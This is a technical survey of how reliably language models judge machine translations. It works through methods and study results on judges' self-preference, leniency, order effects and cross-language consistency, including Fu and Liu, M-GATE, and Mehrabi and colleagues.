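The arguments imply different patterns in a judge's errors. Suppose that of 100 incorrect translations, 60 are slips and 40 come from gaps in the translator's knowledge. If the translator judges them and catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the gaps, its specificity, the share of incorrect translations it catches, is 58%. An unrelated judge that catches 90% of the slips and 70% of the gaps has a specificity of 82%. If a reference translation lets both judges catch 90% of each kind, this 24-point difference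 disappears.

The table shows what a researcher should find if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Specificity on own errors | Effect of adding a reference | Effect of rewording the translations | Same-family judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can recognise errors it could not avoid | As high as on others' errors | No gap to close | No gap to close | No different from the translator |
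| Translator and judge share a misunderstanding | Lower | Gap mostly closes | Gap remains | Smaller gap, unless it has the same misunderstanding |
| Familiar wording looks right | Lower | Gap narrows where the reference exposes a change in meaning | Gap mostly closes | Smaller gap, depending on how similar its wording is |
| The model's translations are better | As high as on others' errors | Higher acceptance rate remains | Higher acceptance rate remains | Also accepts more of them |

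Misunderstanding the source and favoring familiar wording would both lower a model's specificity on its own errors, so lower specificity alone can't show which is responsible. One way to tell them apart is to give the judge the same wrong translation in different words. A judge that takes *Kiefer* to mean "jaw" should also accept "There is a fracture in the jaw", whoever wrote it, but a judge influenced by familiar wording should be less likely to accept it. People would have to check the reworded translations, because rewording can correct an error or introduce one.

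## Experiments that measure self-preference

A judge may give its own translation a high score because the translation is good, because it scores all translations generously, or because it favours its own work. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as scores from bilingual readers. Suppose the readers and the judge both score translations from 0 to 100.

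| | Judge's average | Readers' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge's own translations** | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| **Another model's translations** | 78 | 76 | 2 |

The judge rates its own translations 7 points higher than the other model's. The readers also rate them higher, by 4 points, so quality accounts for 4 of the 7. The judge overrates the other model's translations by 2 points, which is leniency, and its own by 5, so the extra 3 points are self-preference.

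Comparing only the judge's two averages would give 7 points, but that figure wrongly counts a difference in quality as favouritism. Comparing the judge with the readers on its own translations alone would give 5 points, which is also wrong because the judge's leniency is counted as favouritism. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) finds that most earlier work takes one of these shortcuts.

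### Separating the causes with a regression

Spiliopoulou and colleagues combine the two comparisons in one equation for the score that judge j gives an output:

score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ·S + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η + ε

- **S** is the average human score for the output, used as the measure of its quality.
- **βⱼ** is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. At 1, they rise and fall by the same amount.
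- **α** is a starting level shared by all judges, and **δⱼ** raises it for a lenient judge or lowers it for a harsh one.
- **γⱼ** is self-preference. "Own" is 1 if the judge produced the output and 0 otherwise.
- **λ** is family preference. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family produced the output.
- **η** adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or completeness, and **ε** is the remaining error.

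In the researchers' example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If humans score the judge's output and another model's output at 0.5 each, the judge scores its own output 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the other model's 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

The same bias can be impossible to see from the judge's scores alone. If the judge's own output has a quality of 0.3 and the other output has a quality of 0.6, the judge scores them 0.49 and 0.48 and looks impartial. If the qualities are 0.8 and 0.5, it scores them 0.89 and 0.40, a gap almost twice the size of the bias.

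Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the equation to 5,364 outputs that nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families wrote in response to 596 prompts. The tasks included question answering and summarisation but not translation. Three trained raters scored each output on six qualities, and the nine models judged the outputs on the same graded scales.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs more harshly than others', mainly when judging faithfulness to the source text. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most judges favoured their own outputs more in question answering than in summarisation.

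These effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and the maximum of 1. The gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the size of the bias, so the choice of judge could change which model ranked higher.

The estimates depend on how well the human scores measure quality. Suppose an unbiased judge follows true quality exactly, but the human ratings are so noisy that the regression estimates β at 0.5. If the judge's own outputs are truly better by 0.10, the regression counts 0.05 of this as quality and the other 0.05 as self-preference. For the same reason, it would underestimate a weaker model's bias. The raters here all agreed 81% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 on a measure similar to kappa, partly because nearly all the scores were high.

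As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with average scores from judges outside each model family, and the pattern of biases remained similar. Controlling for output length also barely changed the estimates. Other stylistic biases could still distort the estimates. If a judge scores formal text higher than the human raters do, and also writes formally, the regression counts the difference as self-preference.

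When people label only a sample of the outputs, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend correcting the judge's scores with separate error estimates for outputs from its own model family and for all others. This avoids applying an error rate measured on one group to the other.

### Choosing between two translations

A judge that must pick the better of two outputs can't be lenient, since it has to reject one of them. Pairwise choices therefore remove one of the three explanations, and an independent panel can help with quality. Chen and colleagues use this approach in the DBG score, which stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

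DBG = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own output − share in which the panel picks it

In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers less often than the panel did, so its score is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 points.

One of Chen and colleagues' tests used 500 German sentences from WMT's 2019 news translation task. The judge saw each sentence with two English translations, one of them its own, but no reference translation. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 2.5 points when it judged its own translations against those of Qwen2.5-7B.

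That is a difference of about 12 sentences. If the judge and the panel disagreed on 30% of the pairs, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, so the result is compatible with no bias. Llama's score was 10.5 against the same opponent on general instructions. Two translations of one sentence usually resemble each other more than two answers to an open question, so a judge may have less of its own style to favour.

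Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about translation, because people judged the same pairs as the models. Three annotators per language direction compared about 1,600 pairs of English-to-Chinese translations and as many Russian-to-Chinese pairs for faithfulness, fluency and style. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o then judged pairs that included translations by the August version, and Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs that included translations by Qwen2-72B.

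Strictly, the judges were assessing translations by models from their own family, not their own translations, although the two versions of GPT-4o are only three months apart. Each judge preferred its predecessor's translations in both language directions and on all three criteria, and did so more strongly than the other judges. Since all the judges compared the same translations, quality can't easily explain the difference. Gao and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same model family as the translator.

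Pairwise choices can exaggerate the self-preference that binary verdicts would show, however, because model judges rarely declare a tie. The annotators called 38% of the English–Chinese pairs equal in fluency and 70% equal in style. GPT-4o labelled only 2% of the fluency ties as ties and picked a winner in the rest.

Suppose a model compares its own translations with those of an equally good translator. Each is clearly better in 30% of the pairs, and the other 40% are ties. If the model judges the clear cases correctly but picks its own translation in three-quarters of the ties, it will give itself 60% of the wins, a 20-point lead. If both translations in every tied pair are correct, a judge that labels each translation correct or incorrect can accept both, which removes the lead.

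The order of the two translations also affects the verdict. Across Gao and colleagues' seven judges, swapping the order changed about a third of the English–Chinese verdicts on each criterion. GPT-4o picked whichever translation came first in 70% of its style comparisons. A judge that tends to pick the first translation will appear to favour itself if its own translation comes first more often.

A test of self-preference can mislead even if it shows each pair of answers in both orders. When Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on general instructions, swapping the order changed its choice in more than 45% of pairs. With those pairs excluded, Haiku picked its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the panel picked Haiku's answer 88.0% of the time. But the remaining pairs were probably the clearest ones, in which judges pick the better answer more often, so self-preference may explain little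 of the gap.

### Round trips through another language

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) is the largest study that measures self-preference on translations, covering 53 models in 82 configurations. Each model translated 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then translated its own output back into English. Judges compared the original sentence with the version that came back. They never saw the text in the other language, so a judge could assess a translation into Fijian and back without being able to read Fijian.

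The sentences contained things that translation often loses, such as irony, idioms and pronouns that could refer to either of two people. Each sentence, except for a few simple controls, came with a statement of the meaning the translation had to keep. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored every round-trip translation from 1 to 5 rather than as correct or incorrect, with full marks for any paraphrase that kept the meaning.

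All three judges were among the models tested. To measure self-preference, Burkert and colleagues took each judge's score for a round trip and subtracted the average of the other two judges' scores for the same round trip. They then compared this difference for outputs from the judge's own developer with the difference for outputs from other developers.

| Judge | Lead of its developer's models, raw scores | Same, relative to the other two judges | Own exact model, relative to the other two judges (harder half of the sentences) |
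|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.284 | +0.007 | +0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.355 | +0.027 | +0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.181 | −0.001 | +0.036 |

More than 90% of each lead in the raw scores disappears in the second column, because the other judges also rated these developers' models highly. Nearly all of the apparent strong favouritism therefore reflects better translation.

Burkert and colleagues report a pooled preference of +0.025 for models from the judge's own developer. Much of this is probably due to one judge's leniency. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini gave scores about 0.10 points higher than the other two judges did, regardless of which model wrote the output, and OpenAI had more configurations in the test than Google or Anthropic. Pooling therefore puts an unusually large share of the lenient judge's scores in the same-developer group.

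In a rough check using the published figures, weighting each judge's averages by the number of configurations gives a pooled preference of 0.023, close to the reported one. Calculating the preference separately for each judge and then averaging with the same weights gives only 0.007. On the harder half of the sentences, the reported pooled preference of +0.034 is larger than that of any single judge, so it cannot be an average of the judges' preferences.

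The family effect is concentrated in Google's judge, but all three judges favoured their own exact model. The pooled self-judgement effect is +0.035 points (95% interval 0.014 to 0.056), equivalent to a judge scoring about one round trip in 29 a point too high. With two other judges on the panel, the effect on the final score is about 0.01, far too small to change the ranking of most models.

The result is reassuring about judging English phrasing, but it is weaker evidence about judging a foreign text. The judges had the original English and usually a statement of its meaning, which should expose most errors. They also didn't have to understand the intermediate translation. A consistent misreading can survive a round trip, and comparing judges won't reveal it.

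Comparing the judges with each other also can't reveal a preference that all three share. Burkert and colleagues therefore had three professional linguists score 300 of the round trips, in 12 languages, using the same information as the judges. The panel's average score correlated with the linguists' at 0.78, and the linguists agreed with one another somewhat less than the judges did. This supports the panel's scores in general, but it doesn't test self-preference because the comparison doesn't separate a judge's own outputs from the rest.

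The linguists' scores show that the judges' leniency can vary by language group. The judges were harsher than the linguists by 0.29 points in high-resource languages and 0.35 in the middle group, but no harsher in low-resource languages. If this holds outside the sample, the panel understates the gap between German and Tigrinya by roughly 0.3 points, almost ten times the pooled self-preference.

A separate part of M-GATE shows that the models were lenient even when judging sentences written by linguists, where self-preference could not be the cause. The models said whether sentences in 30 languages contained a grammar or spelling error, and they more often accepted a faulty sentence than rejected a correct one.

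The best models had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of only 0.36, but the linguists had chosen sentences that other models had misjudged. On 541 more ordinary sentences, five of the tested configurations scored between 0.68 and 0.94. The models were judging grammar, and a grammatical sentence can still mistranslate its source.

### A biased judge or a lenient one?

*MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect for Sanskrit. The researchers translated 1,000 verses into English with 12 versions of a system built on Google's Gemma models. One judge, Gemma 4 26B, worked inside the system, choosing between drafts and sending weak ones back for revision. The other, GPT-4o-mini, scored only the finished translations. Both judges listed errors, and a program started from 100 points and subtracted 25 for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for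 each minor one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the Gemma judge scored every version of the system 2 to 7 points higher than GPT-4o-mini did. This gap is well beyond chance, since running the same system twice changed GPT-4o-mini's scores by only about 0.2 points. They describe the gap as a direct measurement of self-preference and report only GPT-4o-mini's scores as results.

Using an outside judge was sensible, but the gap between the Gemma judge and GPT-4o-mini doesn't show self-preference, because GPT-4o-mini may simply be harsh. Every translator in the study was a Gemma model, so there is no way to check how lenient the Gemma judge is with other models' translations. Without that comparison, neither the regression nor any other calculation can separate the judge's general leniency from a preference for its own family.

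The experiment lacks a control in which both judges score translations from an unrelated model. Suppose the Gemma judge scores Gemma's translations 5 points higher than the GPT-4o-mini judge does. If it also scores the unrelated model's translations 5 points higher, the whole gap is a difference in leniency. If it scores them only 1 point higher, the other 4 points are evidence of favouritism. The unrelated model should not be from OpenAI, because GPT-4o-mini might favour its translations, and the result would then combine the two judges' biases.

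The Gemma judge's role inside the system could also have inflated its scores. When a judge picks the highest-scoring of several drafts, the winner's score is often high partly by luck. If the same scores are then used to measure the judge's opinion of the result, they will be too high even without favouritism. This can't explain the gap for the simplest version, which made a single draft, but it may explain part of why the gap varied from 2 to 7 points.

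Whatever its cause, the gap might change few binary verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's average score was about 85, so the typical translation lost about 15 points, the equivalent of three major errors. A judge that found only two would score it 5 points higher but would still have to reject it under the rule that allows no major or critical errors.

### Whether better models are less biased

If self-preference came mainly from poor judgement, more capable models should show less of it. Chen and colleagues found this pattern on general instructions. Against the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

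Random guessing could produce much of that pattern. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If the panel prefers that judge's answers in only 8% of pairs, because the model is weak, its DBG score is 50 − 8 = 42 points even though it has no self-preference. A fairer test would pair each judge with a translator of similar quality, so that random picks would score about zero.

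The larger models don't form a clear trend either. Three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had DBG scores of 2.6 for the standard version, 4.8 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason, and 0.6 for the reasoning model QwQ. QwQ could not favour its own answers much more than the panel did, because the panel already preferred them 92% of the time.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend to Chen and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own outputs while two weaker Claude models did not, and Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest models in the study, underrated its own. Guessing distorts their regression less, because a judge that scores at random has a β near zero and gives its own outputs no higher scores on average.

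Training may affect self-preference more than size does. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The shared training probably made the two models' answers more alike, so each judge favoured its own less. Translation models from two developers could likewise be fairly impartial towards each other because they learned from the same text, but they could also make the same mistakes.

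### What a test of binary verdicts would need

None of these studies reports how often a judge accepts its own incorrect translations compared with other models' incorrect translations. This comparison is the most important one for binary verdicts, because a measure of general preference may not show whether the judge is more lenient toward its own errors.

With binary labels, the human score S in the regression is 1 for a correct translation and 0 for an incorrect one. The starting level, α + δ, becomes the share of other models' incorrect translations that the judge accepts, or 1 − Sp. The slope β becomes Se + Sp − 1, which is Youden's J. But γ is still a single number, as if the judge favoured its own correct and incorrect translations equally.

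In the earlier example of two equally good translators, the regression would estimate γ at 6 points, the gap in acceptance rates. That figure doesn't show that the judge accepted 40% of its own errors and only 20% of the other model's. A regression for binary verdicts needs separate γs for correct and incorrect translations.

Even a difference in false acceptances may arise because one translator's errors are harder to spot. A third, unrelated judge can label the same translations to help account for this. The figures below are invented and assume that people have confirmed every translation is incorrect.

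| | A's errors accepted | B's errors accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| **Judge B** | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| **Judge C (unrelated)** | 35% | 25% | 10 points |

Every judge accepts more of A's errors than B's, so A's errors are probably harder to spot. The difference is 10 points for judge C and 20 for judge A, which leaves 10 points of self-preference for A. Judge B accepts the fewest errors overall, but its difference is also 10 points, so it is stricter without favouring itself.

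The calculation assumes that judges A and C find the same kinds of error difficult. If A is poor at noticing omissions and its translations contain many of them, A will seem to favour itself even though it would miss anyone's omissions. Matching the errors reduces this risk. Annotators label each error by type and severity, and the researcher compares like with like:

excess = Σ wₖ (fₖ,own − fₖ,other)

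Here k is a group of similar errors, such as major omissions, and each f is the share of that group that the judge accepts. The weights w add up to 1 and are the same for both translators, so the result doesn't change just because one translator makes a larger number of subtle errors. Suppose judge A accepts 50% of its own major omissions and 48% of B's, and 30% of its own major mistranslations and 20% of B's. With equal weights, the excess is 6 points, and 5 of those points come from the mistranslations.

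Matching removes differences in severity, but it can't identify the cause of the remaining excess. The model may misread the source the same way when translating and judging, or it may prefer familiar wording. Distinguishing these causes would still require the tests described earlier, which add a reference or reword the candidate.

Such a study also needs many incorrect translations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect in the table, it would need about 670 from each translator if the judges' verdicts were independent, or about 330 if verdicts on the same translation had a correlation of 0.5. Where 5% of translations contain a major error, people would have to check about 6,700 translations per translator to find 330 incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect translations into matched groups makes each group smaller and its rates less certain.

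Fiedler's study of multiple-choice questions comes closest, because it reports error rates separately for each model being judged. The judge from the same family as one of these models did not favour that model.

The test is hardest to run in low-resource languages, where Xu and colleagues found the strongest self-preference, because it needs an unrelated judge that can tell easy errors from difficult ones. A judge with little ability in Aymara will accept both translators' errors at about the same rate. Judge A's entire 20-point difference would then look like self-preference, even if half of it came from errors that any competent reader would find hard to spot.

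## Judging the same content in different languages

Bilingual annotators are hardest to find for low-resource languages, so a test that needs no new human labels is useful. *Parallel text*, the same content in several languages, makes such a test possible. Suppose an English sentence has good human translations into German, Czech and Hebrew. A judge should accept all three. If it rejects only the Hebrew one, the language has probably affected the verdict.

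Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The table shows three imaginary judges, each labeling good translations of the same 1,000 sentences into two languages.

| Judge | Translations accepted | Same verdict in both languages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a random 6% in each language | 94% | 89% | 0 |
| Rejects the same 6% of sentences in both | 94% | 100% | 1 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | undefined |

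The first two judges are equally accurate, but the first has a kappa of 0 and the second has a kappa of 1. The third is perfectly accurate and consistent on this test, but it would also accept every incorrect translation. A test made only of correct translations measures sensitivity, so it can't show whether a judge is too lenient.

### Five judges on human translations

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind, which used parallel text in 25 languages. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, the last of which was trained specifically for multilingual use. They judged translations, summaries, dialogue, and answers to reading-comprehension questions and school mathematics problems. They received English instructions to write a short justification followed by "correct" or "incorrect".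 In a second run, they gave grades from 1 to 5.

The translation test used 196 English sentences from WMT's 2023 competition, with human translations into Chinese, Czech, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian. The judge saw each source sentence and its human translation, with no separate reference. Every human translation counted as correct, so the accuracy Fu and Liu report is the judge's sensitivity.

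| Judge | Human translations accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.2% | 0.13 | 90% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 92.6% | 0.13 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.4% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 0.17 | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a is the acceptance rate and κ is Fleiss' kappa, the average agreement between two languages is

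agreement = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − κ)

GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages 90% of the time, while Llama 3.3 did so only 58% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Their kappa scores are similarly low because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, and GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everything, so its verdicts would usually match by chance.

The acceptance rate doesn't fully explain the low kappas. Qwen2.5 accepted about as many reading-comprehension answers (93%) as translations (92%), but its kappa was 0.36 on the answers and 0.08 on the translations. These figures imply that when it rejected an answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another about 40% of the time, compared with about 15% for translations.

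A likely reason is that each translation of a sentence is a separate piece of work with its own possible errors, whereas a doubtful answer to a question is doubtful in every language. If the Czech translator made a slip that the German translator avoided, a good judge should reject the Czech translation and accept the German one, which would lower kappa. Fu and Liu suggest that GPT-4o's lower acceptance rate reflects stricter standards. Nobody checked whether the human translations it rejected contained errors. If some did, its true sensitivity is higher than 86%.

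Low kappas are therefore weaker evidence of language bias in translation than in question answering. The five judges' kappas for yes-or-no verdicts average 0.13 on translation and between 0.19 and 0.33 on the other four tasks. Fu and Liu report an overall average of about 0.3, but the values they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

The study doesn't give the acceptance rate for translation in each language, which is the figure a researcher comparing languages would most like to know. GPT-3.5's average of 94% could mean 94% in all seven languages, or about 96% in six and 85% in the seventh. In the second case, the judge would make the seventh language look much harder to translate into than it is.

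The study's warning about low-resource languages also comes from the other tasks. In reading comprehension, the judges' verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with their English ones at kappas of 0.30 to 0.61. In mathematics, one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002. A newer study, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), found a similar pattern in question answering across 23 language versions of one test. In high- and mid-resource languages, a judge called Jev was nearly as consistent with its own English verdicts as GPT-6.1 was with its own, but it was further behind in most low-resource languages.

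### Attempts to make verdicts more consistent

Fu and Liu tested several ways to improve consistency, with little success on translation. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading comprehension, but only from 0.113 to 0.128 on translation. With a more detailed grading guide, the gain on translation was even smaller, from 0.115 to 0.120. With 196 sentences, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

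Larger models were not reliably more consistent. When Fu and Liu compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the 14-billion version graded translations more consistently than the 72-billion one. The larger Aya model was more consistent than the smaller one, but the improvement on translation was limited.

They also took a majority vote of Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Aya. For yes-or-no verdicts, the vote's kappa was 0.12 to 0.25 higher than the least consistent judge's on the four tasks other than translation. On translation, it was 0.073, slightly below the least consistent judge's 0.078. Voting on grades gave a higher kappa of 0.208, but Llama 3.3 alone had the same kappa.

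A majority vote can improve accuracy without improving kappa. If the three judges erred independently, their majority would accept about 93% of the human translations, far more than Llama 3.3's 54%. Fu and Liu don't report the majority's accuracy, so the 93% figure is only an estimate.

One recommendation is to limit a judge's options, because yes-or-no verdicts were usually more consistent than grades. On translation, however, three of the five judges were more consistent when they gave grades. Kappa, which measures this consistency, depends on how often a judge uses each label, so comparing its values for two labels and for five can't settle which format is better.

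*When Languages Disagree* (2026) describes a method that encourages a judge to reach the same verdict on equivalent items in different languages. The method raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.39 on Wino-X, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and from 0.24 to 0.32 on a story-completion test. Voting over repeated verdicts in one language did about as well as a single verdict, presumably because the judge made the same mistakes each time. Neither test involved judging machine translations.

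### Changing the prompt

A different prompt might make a judge more reliable in some languages and less reliable in others. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested nine prompting strategies across 27 languages and four tasks, using four open models as judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The models gave more than a million scores from 1 to 5, so the results apply to grades rather than binary verdicts.

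Seven of the strategies covered translation. The simplest was a zero-shot prompt in English. The others added scored examples, asked for a separate score on each criterion, gave the judge the role of a professional translator, warned it not to penalise text for being in another language, gave the instructions in the candidate's language, or had the judge translate the candidate into English before scoring.

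Mehrabi and colleagues ranked the strategies by average score, then measured how closely pairs of judges agreed on the ranking. A correlation of 1 means two judges ranked the strategies identically.

| Languages | Average correlation between judges, translation |
|---|---|
| High-resource (such as French and German) | 0.46 |
| Mid-resource (Catalan, Persian, Arabic) | 0.02 |
| Low- to mid-resource (Hausa, Swahili) | 0.39 |
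| Low-resource (such as Yoruba and Amharic) | 0.04 |

Agreement fell from 0.46 to 0.04 between the highest and lowest groups, but not steadily. With seven strategies and six pairs of judges, unrelated rankings would usually give an average between about −0.2 and 0.2. The judges therefore seem to have agreed somewhat in the first and third groups, but not in the other two. The ranking also shows only which prompt produces the highest scores, so a prompt can come first by making a judge more lenient without making it more accurate.

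#### Bias or real differences in quality

Mehrabi and colleagues also found that, in translation, the language accounted for 32.5% of the variation in scores and the choice of judge for less than 1%. From these figures alone, the judges appear to be heavily biased by language.

Most of the effect came from one dataset, SSA-MTE, which contains about 12,600 of the roughly 17,000 translations and covers 11 African languages. It is also the only translation dataset in the main test whose candidates came from translation systems; the candidates in all the others were human references. Without SSA-MTE, the language accounted for 3.0% of the variation and the judge for 4.8%.

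Translation systems do better in some languages than in others, so the judges may have been right to score some languages lower. The same dataset, SSA-MTE, accounts for most of the gap between English and low-resource languages. With the zero-shot prompt, the gap was 0.59 points when SSA-MTE was included and 0.06 when it was not.

The small remaining effect doesn't show that the judges were unbiased, because the references averaged above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for scores to vary. The published prompts also have separate slots for the reference and the candidate. When the candidate was itself the reference, the judge may have been comparing two identical texts, which requires no knowledge of the language.

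Human reference translations are roughly equal in quality across languages, but they contain few errors for a judge to miss. System outputs contain errors, but their quality differs between languages, and only human labels can separate that difference from a judge's bias.

### The language of the instructions

Someone judging translations into Swahili could write the instructions in English or Swahili. Mehrabi and colleagues compared the two options for 19 languages. The table shows how much the average score changed when the instructions were in the candidate's language instead of English, over all the tasks that covered each language.

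| Judge | All 19 languages | Spanish | Persian | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | +1.84 | +1.25 | +1.33 | +0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | −0.91 | −0.37 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | +0.22 | −1.19 | −1.20 | −2.16 |

Changes this large would alter many binary verdicts. For example, if a score of 4 or more counts as correct, a Swahili text that Aya scores at 4.5 under English instructions would pass, but it would fail if its score dropped by 1.2 points.

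Gemma's increase may have little to do with language. With the zero-shot English prompt, it gave human-written answers to questions an average score of 2.29, far below the other judges' averages. Its scores were in the normal range under every other strategy, including those with English instructions. Switching the instructions to Spanish or Swahili may have raised its scores just by avoiding a problem with that one prompt.

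Poor translation of the instructions could explain some of Aya's decrease, since native speakers had checked the prompts for only some of the languages. It can't easily explain the 1.19-point drop in Persian, where the researchers used a verified prompt.

SSA-MTE includes human quality scores, so it can show whether a change in instructions made the judges more accurate. These are the correlations between the judges' scores and the human ones:

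| Strategy | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions, professional role | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English instructions, warning about language | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Instructions in the candidate's language | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Candidate first translated into English | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Instructions in the candidate's language gave Gemma the highest correlation in the table and Aya the lowest. Giving the judge a professional role was safer, since it was best or nearly best for all four judges. Translating the candidate into English first worked poorly for every judge, perhaps because the translation hid errors or introduced new ones.

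Even the highest of these correlations is modest, and it may overstate how well the judges tell good translations from bad ones within a language, because the calculation pools 11 languages. If a judge gave low scores to every translation in the languages that systems translate badly, regardless of each translation's quality, its scores would still correlate with the human scores.

Other research suggests that comparisons made with instructions in one language may not hold in another. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean customer-support conversations, describes an experiment in which judges assessed software-writing agents using the same instructions in five languages. The judges' ranking changed with the language, and they agreed poorly with one another in all five.

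### Three languages in one judgment

Judging a translation involves the languages of the source, the candidate translation and the instructions. In a study of question answering, Yeom and colleagues varied the languages of the question, the answer and the judging instructions, using every combination of English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions, then judged their own answers using P(True), the probability of "True" described earlier.

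The researchers kept each answer fixed while changing the language of the instructions, so any change in P(True) came from the instructions. On average, the changes were small. The chance that a correct answer had a higher P(True) than an incorrect one varied by at most 2 percentage points between instruction languages. Calibration error, the average gap between P(True) and the actual share of correct answers, varied by up to 4 points. French instructions gave the best calibration on all three question sets, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the worst.

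Even when the language of the instructions changes P(True) only slightly on average, it can change it greatly for individual answers. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the instructions were in English or French, but below 0.001 when they were in Chinese or Hindi. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the model accepted its own answer would depend on the language of the instructions.

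The models separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better when the answer was in the same language as the question or the instructions. The gain was about 2 to 3 points on two of the three question sets and much smaller on the third. A translation and its source are in different languages, so the instructions to a model judging the translation can match only one of them. We don't know whether matching either one helps, and Aya's results with translated instructions suggest that it can make the judgments worse.

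### How an unchecked judge hid a language gap

To decide which answers were correct, Yeom and colleagues used a separate judge, M-Prometheus-14B, which is trained to evaluate text in many languages. Five of the researchers then rated a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with 80.3% of the 935 ratings that remained after exclusions, with a balanced accuracy of 81% and a kappa of 0.60.

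The judge erred in opposite directions on different datasets, which those overall figures don't show. On two sets of open questions, it was too strict, with acceptance rates 6 and 8 percentage points below those of the human reviewers. On MMMLU, a multiple-choice test translated from English, it was far too lenient, accepting 66.0% of the answers when the reviewers accepted only 37.9%. Its specificity on MMMLU was 53%, and the acceptance rates imply a sensitivity of about 96%.

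On MMMLU, the judge's labels would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8. The judge's leniency explains much of this shrinkage. Its sensitivity was 0.96 and its specificity was 0.53, which gives a Youden's J of 0.49, so a judge with these same error rates in both languages would have shrunk the gap to about 10 points. The remaining 6 points of shrinkage suggest that the judge was more lenient towards answers to Hindi questions. The calculation is rough, because the reviewers also marked an answer wrong if it gave the right option for a bad reason.

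The true gap is probably smaller than 19.8 points, because some translated questions were faulty. In a check of 24 MMMLU questions per language, reviewers found major defects in 2 of the English ones but in up to 10 of the Chinese and Hindi ones. Some fractions, for example, had turned into dates. A model can't reliably pick the right option if the translation has changed it, but its wrong answers still count as errors.

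*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) confirms that the Hindi version has problems, although its publisher describes it as a human translation. Hindi speakers on the research team found ungrammatical sentences that looked like old machine translation. In a blind comparison of 50 questions, 45% of their votes went to a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38% to an edited version, leaving at most 17% for the original. A judge, or the model it is judging, can therefore look biased against a language when the parallel texts differ in quality.

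#### Strictness by language

The judge's strictness also varied with the language in which the model had been told to answer. On questions about the history, geography and culture of particular countries, the differences between its acceptance rate and the reviewers' were as follows:

| Requested answer language | Judge's acceptance rate minus reviewers' |
|---|---|
| English | 0 points |
| Korean | 0 points |
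| Japanese | −2 points |
| French | −8 points |
| Chinese | −11 points |
| Hindi | −14 points |

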